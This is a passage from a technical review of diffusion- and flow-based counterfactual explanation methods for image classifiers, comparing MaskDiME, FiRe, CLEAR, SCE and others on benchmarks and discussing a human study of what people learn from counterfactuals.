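Suppose that codes for nines centre on 1, codes for sevens centre on −1, and a slanted hand adds 0.2. Lifting removes the original class from the code, which moves a slanted nine from 1.2 to 0.2. Landing then adds the new class, which moves it to −0.8, a seven with the same slant. A full leap discards everything about the original class, so an eight with the same slant would end up as the same seven. To stay closer to the original, LeapFactual takes many partial leaps, checks the classifier's output after each one, and in effect stops once the label has changed. Its objective has no distance term, so closeness depends on the small steps and the preserved style. The fidelity of the images comes from a pretrained generator.

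The method can then add injection leaps, which land slightly further than they lift, to move the image from the classifier's boundary to the true one. For pictures of galaxies, Cao and colleagues used 250 partial leaps of size 0.1, followed by injection leaps with a lifting step of 1 and a landing step of 1.025. They tested this by retraining a weak galaxy classifier that had seen only a fifth of the training data. Adding its ordinary counterfactuals for every other class, labelled with their target classes, reduced its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%. Adding counterfactuals with injection raised it to 82.4%.

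This suggests that the new labels are correct more often for images with injection. But the flow network learned from the classifier's labels, so it has no independent information about the true boundary. Injection moves an image towards what is typical of everything the classifier puts in the target class. If the classifier associates a copyright tag with smiling, injection may strengthen the tag. That would help find the fault, but it wouldn't help produce correctly labelled training images.

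LeapFactual explains whatever assigned the labels and needs no gradients. Cao and colleagues used it on a small digit classifier, the galaxy classifier, and CLIP, a model of images and text. CLIP stood in for human annotators and sorted faces into smiling and not smiling. Each new classifier requires training a new flow network but not a new image generator.

### Masks in MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR

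Guidance can change the whole image, which makes it hard to see which change altered the classifier's prediction. In 2026, a group at the Technical University of Denmark that included some of the same researchers published three methods that restrict changes to a region selected using the classifier's gradients or activations.

#### MaskDiME

MaskDiME keeps DiME's loss, which combines the classification loss with a perceptual distance and an L1 distance, but computes it on the one-step clean estimate. At each step, Guo and colleagues compute the gradient of the classification loss at the current clean estimate and select the pixels where it is largest. For smiles, the first mask takes the top 5%, or about 820 pixels in a 128 by 128 image. A second mask keeps the top half of these pixels. They then expand both masks slightly to form connected regions.

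The method applies the guided denoising step inside the larger mask and fills the rest of the noisy image with the original, noised to the level of that step. It then passes the classifier a clean image in which only the pixels inside the smaller mask can differ from the original. With a single mask, the classifier's gradient faded too early and the distance terms dominated. The method recalculates both masks at each step, so the editable region can follow a mouth as its shape changes.

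The method needs no training. Guo and colleagues applied it to existing classifiers for smiles and age, for whether a car should drive on or slow down, and for pairs of similar ImageNet classes such as cougar and cheetah.

#### FiRe

In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop the sequence of falling noise levels. Edits are hard to confine to one place when noise is high, and little can still be changed when it is low. FiRe mixes the original with noise once, at an intermediate level, and then repeatedly improves the noisy image. A separate network, Pixel Mean Flow, predicts the clean image from the noisy one in a single step.

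Each round updates the noisy image Z by

Z ← M · (Z − η_k · G) + (1 − M) · Z_start

where G is the gradient of a loss for the class and the distance from the original. The mask M contains every region selected so far, so that an edit begun in one round can continue in the next. Outside it, Z returns to its starting value. A second mask with soft edges decides how much of the predicted clean image is visible, and the original fills the rest.

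After the first round, the step size η_k grows with the number of rounds and shrinks as the target probability approaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the current probability is 0.4, the factor that shrinks the step is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5. FiRe stops when the probability reaches the threshold. If the rounds run out first, it returns the last image, so the user has to check whether the image is valid. The tests used classifiers for smiles and age in faces and for pacemakers in chest X-rays.

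#### CLEAR

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moves the search to an autoencoder's codes, which are much smaller than images. It mixes 60% of the original image's code with 40% noise, then uses a flow model to turn the mixture into a clean code in 20 steps. At each step, the flow model provides a velocity v, and the classifier being explained provides a force u, the direction that most reduces its classification loss.

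The two may conflict. When u points partly against v, CLEAR splits it into a part along the line of v and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the second part and reduces the first by the fraction

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, CLEAR removes half of the opposing part, and at −0.5 or below, all of it. It also caps the adjusted force at the length of v. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* had earlier filtered the classifier's gradient patch by patch, keeping only the parts that agreed with the diffusion model's implicit classifier.

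Like the cone projection, CLEAR makes an ordinary classifier's gradient easier to use, but it takes its reference direction from the generator and needs no second classifier. However, the part of the gradient it removes may contain something the classifier responds to. A direction that opposes the flow leads towards images that are unlikely under the generator, and the classifier might rely on an unusual shortcut found in those images.

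Autoencoders slightly alter everything they reconstruct, so CLEAR finishes by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the final mask. The counterfactual is then identical to the original in that area. Zeng and colleagues explained a DenseNet-121 that classifies smiles and age, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Before it is enlarged, the mask covers the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet.

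All three methods assume that the reason for a decision lies in a limited area. This assumption works for a feature such as a smile, but much less well when the classifier relies on the background or on an object's overall size, because the mask may then exclude most of what would have to change. A local edit from such a method is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies only on that area.

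### Concept layers and distilled classifiers

C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, puts a layer of named concepts inside the denoising network. From a noisy code, this layer predicts a probability for each concept, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses these values to predict the noise. To make a counterfactual, one overwrites a value, for example by setting "smiling" to 1. The method exaggerates the effect by combining two predictions:

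n̂ = (1 + w) · n̂(with the new concepts) − w · n̂(with the predicted concepts)

The paper mainly uses w = 3. A gradient-based mask again limits where the image can change. Outside the mask, C-VCE replaces the predicted noise with the noise that would have turned the original image into the current noisy code, so denoising leads back to the original there.

C-VCE edits an image using what its generator has learned about a concept, such as a smile. An external classifier measures whether the label flipped, and a diagram of the method also shows one supplying the gradient for the mask, but the classifier does not determine what the smile looks like. C-VCE therefore explains its own concept layer more directly than it explains any separate classifier.

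One experiment tried to generate images of women with beards, a combination that is rare in the training data. A latent version of DVCE flipped the classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts, and C-VCE did so in 1.3%. The paper presents C-VCE's low rate as a strength, because the method stays close to the data distribution. But the low rate is a failure for someone who wants to know how the classifier treats bearded women, because C-VCE almost never produces an image that would show this.

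Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, also explain a substitute. They train a linear classifier to imitate the original one, using as its input the embedding z that a foundation model such as CLIP computes for an image. If w is the list of the imitation's weights and v is a direction in the embedding that stands for one feature, they change z to

z′ = z − 2 · (w · z)/(w · v) · v

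This exactly reverses the imitation's score. A diffusion decoder then turns z′ into an image. The calculation needs no gradient search, and repeating it for several directions gives several explanations of the same decision.

However, the formula reverses the score along any direction with nonzero w · v, even one that hardly matters to the classifier. If w · z = 1 and v has length 1, a direction with w · v = 0.5 needs a step of length 4, and one with w · v = 0.01 needs a step of length 200. The step size is therefore part of the explanation, and a very long step may take the embedding far from those of real images. The classifier itself must also assign the new label to the decoded picture, because the calculation guarantees a flip only for the classifier's linear imitation.

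## How the three requirements trade off

Each of these methods has to balance reaching the target class, staying close to the original photograph and looking realistic. Removing one of these requirements from a search shows what it contributed. Vaeth and colleagues did this with XAIDIFF, their diffusion method.

### Dropping one requirement at a time

The experiments used the celebrity faces, with "glasses" as the target class, and SportBalls, a synthetic dataset made by the same researchers. Each SportBalls picture shows three balls, chosen from five kinds, at random positions, sizes and angles on a white background. The classifier detects whether a picture contains a soccer ball, with 96.8% accuracy on test pictures. A good counterfactual removes every soccer ball. The four starting pictures vary in difficulty. In one, the balls are well apart, another has several soccer balls, and in the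 other two a soccer ball is behind another ball or partly hidden.

The adversarial examples in the table come from plain gradient steps on the pixels. The last two rows for each dataset show XAIDIFF without its distance term and without its classifier term, respectively. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Data | Changed images | L1 distance | Target confidence | Extra bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
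| CelebA | Counterfactuals | 0.6 (0.1) | 99.5% (0.3) | −0.4 (0.2) |
| | Adversarial examples | 0.1 (0.0) | 86.5% (20.7) | +1.1 (0.4) |
| | Without closeness | 4.7 (0.7) | 99.3% (0.8) | +0.2 (0.4) |
| | Without validity | 0.6 (0.1) | 49.9% (49.1) | −0.5 (0.2) |
| SportBalls | Counterfactuals | 0.7 (0.3) | 100% (0.0) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| | Adversarial examples | 0.0 (0.0) | 83.4% (29.6) | +0.4 (0.1) |
| | Without closeness | 1.2 (0.3) | 100% (0.0) | +0.6 (0.4) |
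| | Without validity | 0.1 (0.1) | 51.5% (44.2) | 0.0 (0.1) |

Vaeth and colleagues describe the L1 distance as a figure per dimension, but pixel values between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2 on average, so the 4.7 must be on some other scale. The figures are still useful for comparing the rows.

On the face images, the adversarial examples trade fidelity for closeness. They are about six times closer to the originals than the counterfactuals are, but their bits per dimension are 1.5 higher. Their confidence is also lower, but not because of the lower fidelity, since a few more gradient steps would probably have raised it.

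Dropping the closeness requirement improved neither of the other two. The faces moved almost eight times further from the originals, yet the classifier was no more confident and the images were less realistic, needing 0.6 more bits per dimension. The closeness term probably also helps to keep the result realistic, because it holds the result near a real photograph.

The rows without validity are harder to interpret. Vaeth and colleagues write that these images did not change enough to flip the decision. But the confidences average 49.9% with a standard deviation of 49.1, so nearly all of them must be close to 0% or 100%, with about half at each end. Taken literally, this means the classifier assigned high confidence to glasses on about half of the faces, although nothing had steered the images toward that label. The distances are easier to believe. The faces are 0.6 from the originals with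 or without the classifier term, which suggests that most of the distance comes from regenerating the photograph rather than from adding glasses.

#### What 16 images can show

Each average covers 16 images, and each dataset supplied only four starting pictures. For the faces, that is enough to separate this method from this attack, because the gap of 1.5 bits is several times the spread within either group, but it is not enough to estimate how often XAIDIFF would fail on other faces. The averages are also not entirely stable. A second table in the paper gives −0.1 extra bits, not −0.4, for what appear to be the same face counterfactuals.

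On SportBalls, the fidelity score barely separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Their averages differ by 0.1, about what chance would produce with 16 independent images per group, and images that share a starting picture are not independent. If the counterfactuals' scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of them need more bits than the average adversarial example, so no threshold ε would reliably separate the two groups. Images made without the closeness requirement need more bits than the adversarial examples do.

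A viewer could easily tell the two apart, because the soccer balls are gone from the counterfactuals and the adversarial changes are invisible. The problem therefore seems to be the likelihood score, which is higher for simple images. Swapping one patterned ball for another on a white background can change the image's complexity, and therefore its score.

Vaeth and colleagues also asked for three changes at once: glasses, a smile and blond hair. The average distance hardly changed, at 0.57, but target confidence fell from 99.5% to 89.2%.

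### Raising the classifier's weight

Vaeth and colleagues also varied λ, XAIDIFF's weight on the target class, for one photograph, with one counterfactual per setting.

| λ | L1 distance | Target confidence | Extra bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 96.23% | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 98.91% | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 99.92% | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 99.74% | −0.56 |

When λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance grows by a third, and the probability left for "no glasses" falls from 3.77% to 0.08%. Validity and closeness trade off here as the formula suggests, while fidelity changes by no more than 0.05 bits. According to Vaeth and colleagues, the glasses are also harder to recognise in the λ = 0.1 image, so the extra distance made the explanation clearer as well as making the classifier more confident.

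The pattern is not perfectly regular, since confidence drops slightly at the last step and the first two distances are equal. XAIDIFF starts from random noise, so a second run at the same λ would give somewhat different numbers. With only one run per setting, that variation cannot be separated from the effect of the weight. Vaeth and colleagues offer the sweep mainly as a way to present explanations, where a user could look at several versions with their scores and choose one.

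### Three methods from 2026 on one benchmark

The papers on MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR use the same benchmark, in which a method has to add or remove a smile in CelebA-HQ faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The benchmark measures validity by the flip rate and by COUT, which scores the shift in the classifier's output. It measures closeness by face similarity, which compares how a face-recognition network represents the original and changed faces (1 is the highest score), and by the average number of facial attributes that change.

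FID and sFID measure realism. Ordinary FID gives misleadingly good scores to methods that leave most of each image unchanged, because the changed images share most of their pixels with the real photographs. To avoid this, sFID splits the photographs into two halves, compares counterfactuals made from one half with the other half, and averages the results over ten such splits. CD measures how far changes in other attributes depart from the correlations in the training data. Lower is better for the last four columns.

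| Method | Flip rate | COUT | Face similarity | Attributes changed | CD | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| ACE (L1) | 95.0% | 0.55 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 3.04 | 20.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 18.1 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 1.98 | 17.9 |
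| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 17.4 |

RCSB is a diffusion-based method that confines its edits to a fixed region. Guo and colleagues took the older methods' scores from earlier papers, and the two later papers report nearly identical scores for those methods. The CLEAR paper omits FiRe from its table, although the two papers share most of their authors, so comparing their rows assumes that both followed the same protocol.

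The three 2026 methods improve on DiME in validity, closeness and realism, at least as measured by flip rate, face similarity and FID. The trade-off between these requirements is therefore not fixed, and a better search can improve all three.

The newest methods differ little, and none is best on every measure. Flip rates of 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.9% would mean six, four and one failures in 1,000 images. The gain in speed is clearer, with FiRe running about three times as fast as MaskDiME, and CLEAR 2.5 times as fast.

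#### Where the gains in realism come from

FID falls by a factor of nine, from 18.1 for DiME to 1.98 for FiRe, but sFID falls only from 27.7 to 17.9. Some of that difference is expected, because even unedited photographs from one half of the images would not score zero against the other half. Still, part of the improvement in FID must come from leaving pixels unchanged. Guo and colleagues list this bias among MaskDiME's limitations.

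When Zeng and colleagues left out CLEAR's final step, which restores the original pixels outside the mask, FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52 and the number of changed attributes rose from 1.30 to 1.61, while the flip rate stayed at 99.6%. Restoring those pixels is a sensible way to protect the background, but it cannot make the smile inside the mask more convincing.

DiME changes the most attributes but has the lowest CD of the six methods, meaning that its changes follow natural correlations most closely. Guo and colleagues suspect that MaskDiME's CD is higher because it confines the edit to one area. Editing only the mouth, for example, keeps the rest of the face close to the original, but attributes that usually occur together in real photographs may then no longer match.

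#### Stopping early

FiRe has the lowest FID in the table and a lower COUT than every method except ACE, largely because it stops once the target probability reaches a threshold, set here at 0.85. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of FiRe that continues past that threshold.

| Version of FiRe | Flip rate | COUT | Attributes changed | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 0.85 | 99.9% | 0.62 | 1.22 | 1.98 | 17.9 |
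| Does not stop early | 99.9% | 0.66 | 1.42 | 3.47 | 22.9 |

If the generator, mask and classifier stay the same, shifting the classifier's output further makes the counterfactual less realistic and less close to the original image. The flip rate doesn't reflect this trade-off, because the weaker and stronger versions both flip the classifier's decision. MaskDiME showed the same trade-off in a test on the smaller CelebA images, where adding its two masks lowered COUT from 0.96 to 0.87 but improved FID from 15.94 to 0.71.

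Other settings have a best value in the middle. Zeng and colleagues tried mixing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% noise into the original image in FiRe. The flip rate was 87.3% at 20% noise and 99.9% at the other three levels, but FID rose from 1.98 at 40% to 8.14 at 60% and 12.6 at 80%. They attribute the failures at 20% to the small amount of noise, which preserves the input but limits what the method can edit. Yet more attributes changed at 20% than at 40% (3.16 against 1.22). Perhaps the search kept making edits for all 15 rounds without flipping the classifier's decision, in which case too little noise hurt all three requirements.

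#### A harder task

Smiles are easy because they occupy a small area. The ImageNet tasks include turning a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, into a zebra and back. RCSB had by far the best FID on this task, at 8.0 against 24.3 for CLEAR and 32.5 for MaskDiME. But it flipped 94.7% of the images, while CLEAR flipped 99.9% and MaskDiME 99.7%. DiME flipped none. RCSB's images were also less similar to the originals, scoring 0.88 on a similarity measure computed from network features, against 0.96 for CLEAR and 0.94 for MaskDiME. Here a user does have to choose between the best FID and higher flip rates and similarity.

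None of these measures depends on whether a person sees the smile. An untouched photograph would score perfectly on face similarity, attributes changed and FID, and would fail only on the flip rate. A photograph with a faint adversarial pattern would also pass on the flip rate, and might score only slightly worse on the other measures. The diffusion and flow models make such a result less likely, but the benchmark would not reliably detect one.

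### Beyond the smallest realistic change

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that these scores reward the wrong thing. Most methods search for the smallest change along the data manifold that flips the classifier. But a classifier's output has small local irregularities even among realistic images, and the smallest change may depend on one of them. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example that does not reflect how the classifier behaves more broadly. The paper also argues for decisive changes over faint ones.

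It replaces the smallest change with three requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore formulated in 1993 for expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules:

- "Fidelity", in the paper's own sense, requires a plausible change to which the classifier responds strongly. One test is the non-adversarial rate, the share of flips that also work on a retrained copy. Another, the dominant rate, divides how often the counterfactuals change the classifier's main feature by how often that feature really dominates.
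- Understandability requires that few meaningful features change. With Δ as the list of changes in attributes such as hair colour, sparsity is 1 − average(|Δ|)/max(|Δ|), where the average leaves out the largest entry. If one attribute changes by 1 and the others by 0.1 on average, sparsity is 0.9.
- Sufficiency requires enough information to act on, which the paper measures as diversity. For two counterfactuals of the same image, diversity is 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂), which is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions and 1 if the changes are unrelated.

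Pixel distance is not one of the three requirements. A counterfactual that turns the whole background from dark to light changes only one feature, even though its pixel distance from the original is large.

#### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

The paper's method, SCE, has a mechanism for each requirement. It first trains a second network, with smooth activation functions, to imitate the classifier on distorted, blended and adversarial images. This is meant to make the second network follow the classifier's broad trends without its local irregularities. The search then follows the second network's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model. After every step, SCE resets regions of the image to their original pixels, whereas ACE does this only once, at the end. The search stops when the original classifier's prediction changes.

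To find a second counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second must keep the bow tie and might remove a hat instead. For a smiling face, SCE found two ways to lower the "smiling" score. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black without changing the smile.

The table gives results for three of the six combinations of data and classifier. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is the share of all attempts that flipped both the classifier and its copy.

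| Task | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 19.2% | 97% |
| | DiME | 100% | 91.0% | 73.0% | 42.4% | 91% |
| | FastDiME | 100% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 38.8% | 78% |
| | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75% |
| Blond hair | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 41% |
| | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 72.3% | 51.9% | 59% |
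| | FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 72.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 89% |
| Cancer (Camelyon17) | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 55.0% | 18.6% | 16% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 45.9% | 8.3% | 41% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 55.2% | 8.2% | 46% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.6% | 53% |

SCE is well ahead on diversity in all three tasks. It also appears to lead on the non-adversarial rate, but that rate leaves out every failed attempt. When all attempts are counted, SCE comes last on smiles and first on the other two tasks. Leaving out failures can also make a method that usually fails look excellent. ACE flipped the classifier's prediction on only 3.4% of the synthetic Square images, yet it scored 100% on the non-adversarial rate and 99.5% on sparsity.

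An explainer can also raise its dominant rate by overstating a feature. SCE scored 103.9% on the Square images, which means that its counterfactuals changed the main feature more often than that feature dominated the classifier's decisions.

Diversity scores also differ in what they measure. Guo and colleagues ran several methods five times on each face and measured the LPIPS distance between the results, which averaged 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for MaskDiME and 0.02 for ACE. They attribute DiME's higher score to changes in irrelevant background, which don't help explain the classifier's decision. Comparing attributes instead of pixels, as in the test of SCE, avoids some of this problem.

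#### Which parts matter

The paper tests what each mechanism contributes to SCE by removing them one at a time on the Square images. Gain is the share of a classifier's errors that retraining with the counterfactuals eliminates.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
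| No sparsity | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| No smooth imitation | 2.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| No lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Without the diffusion model, more than half of the flips fail on the copy, so realism still matters even though the method doesn't minimise a distance along the manifold. Smoothing matters most for finding a counterfactual at all. The lock raises diversity from 7.4% to 95.5% but adds only 3.5 percentage points of gain, so a second explanation was worth much less here than a good first one. These pictures vary only in the brightness of a square, its two coordinates and the brightness of the background, so a second explanation may be worth more for faces or tissue samples.

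SCE also had the highest gain on the four tasks with a built-in false correlation, with gains ranging from 22.0% on the cancer images to 93.4% on the Square images. The paper describes this test as a simulation of a human study. The simulated user knows exactly which features changed and which should matter, so a high gain shows that the images contained the information, but not that a person would have found it.

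### What people learn from counterfactuals

Few studies test counterfactual explanations on people. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, cite a review in which only about one in three did, often with too few participants. Their own experiment compares closeness with realism directly, though without images. They expected people to learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones.

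#### The Alien Zoo

Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. More of plant 2 helped, but only if the meal also had either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. A decision tree trained on examples of this rule calculated the growth.

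Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people online and paid each of them $4, with a $2 bonus for the ten best players. After every second round, players saw their last two choices next to meals that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, the smallest change that would have produced a better result. The other group saw a plausible one, which had to be a meal from the decision tree's training data. The researchers excluded 26 people for careless play or answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

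The result was the opposite of what they had expected. The closest group's packs grew larger, and the two groups differed significantly in the last two rounds, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The round 11 difference is less certain, because its p-value of 0.012 would not be significant after correcting for testing 12 rounds. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly.

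Players did not notice the difference. The closest group rated the helpfulness of the feedback at 3.70 on average and the plausible group at 3.64, and their usability ratings were just as similar. The closest group was more successful but could not explain the rule any better. When asked which of the five plants mattered, its members got an average of 2.85 right, not reliably above the 2.5 expected from guessing. The plausible group got 3.21 right, which was above chance, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Whether people like an explanation may therefore be a poor measure of whether they have learned from it.

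Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual seems plausible to a person when it resembles what that person did, whether or not it appears in a training set. Smaller changes may also be easier to understand, and a near miss may motivate people to try again, but the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

#### From plants to pictures

The plausible group received explanations with larger changes, but the "plausible" meals were no more realistic than the others. Kuhl and colleagues began with a dataset of 3,276,800 entries that held each of the 32,768 possible combinations 100 times. They trained the tree on a sample of 10,922 entries, partly so that the closest and the plausible counterfactuals would differ. The plausibility rule therefore excluded at least two thirds of the combinations, although these were as realistic in the alien world as the rest.

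A realism requirement is more useful with photographs, because the closest image that changes the classifier's output is often a copy with invisible noise. The experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that when two versions are both readable and realistic, the one with the smaller change may teach more. That would favour FiRe, which stops at the first sufficient smile, over SCE, which is designed to make a more decisive change. But a faint smile is harder to see than one leaf more or less, so small changes in the alien game did not have this disadvantage.

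Whether an explanation helps at all depends on the task. Kuhl and colleagues discuss an earlier study of context-aware systems by Lim and others, in which people who received what-if explanations did no better than people who received none. The features in that study had names like A, B and C, and participants read one explanation after another before being tested. In a separate Alien Zoo experiment, where players had a concrete goal and acted on each explanation, closest counterfactuals did help compared with no explanation.

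The volunteers who judged the edited road scenes for Spanos and colleagues marked when the label should change, so their answers supply a true label for each picture. Testing what people learn about the classifier from the pictures would require showing one group the nearest readable counterfactual and another group a more decisive one, then asking both groups to predict the classifier's answers on photographs they had not seen.
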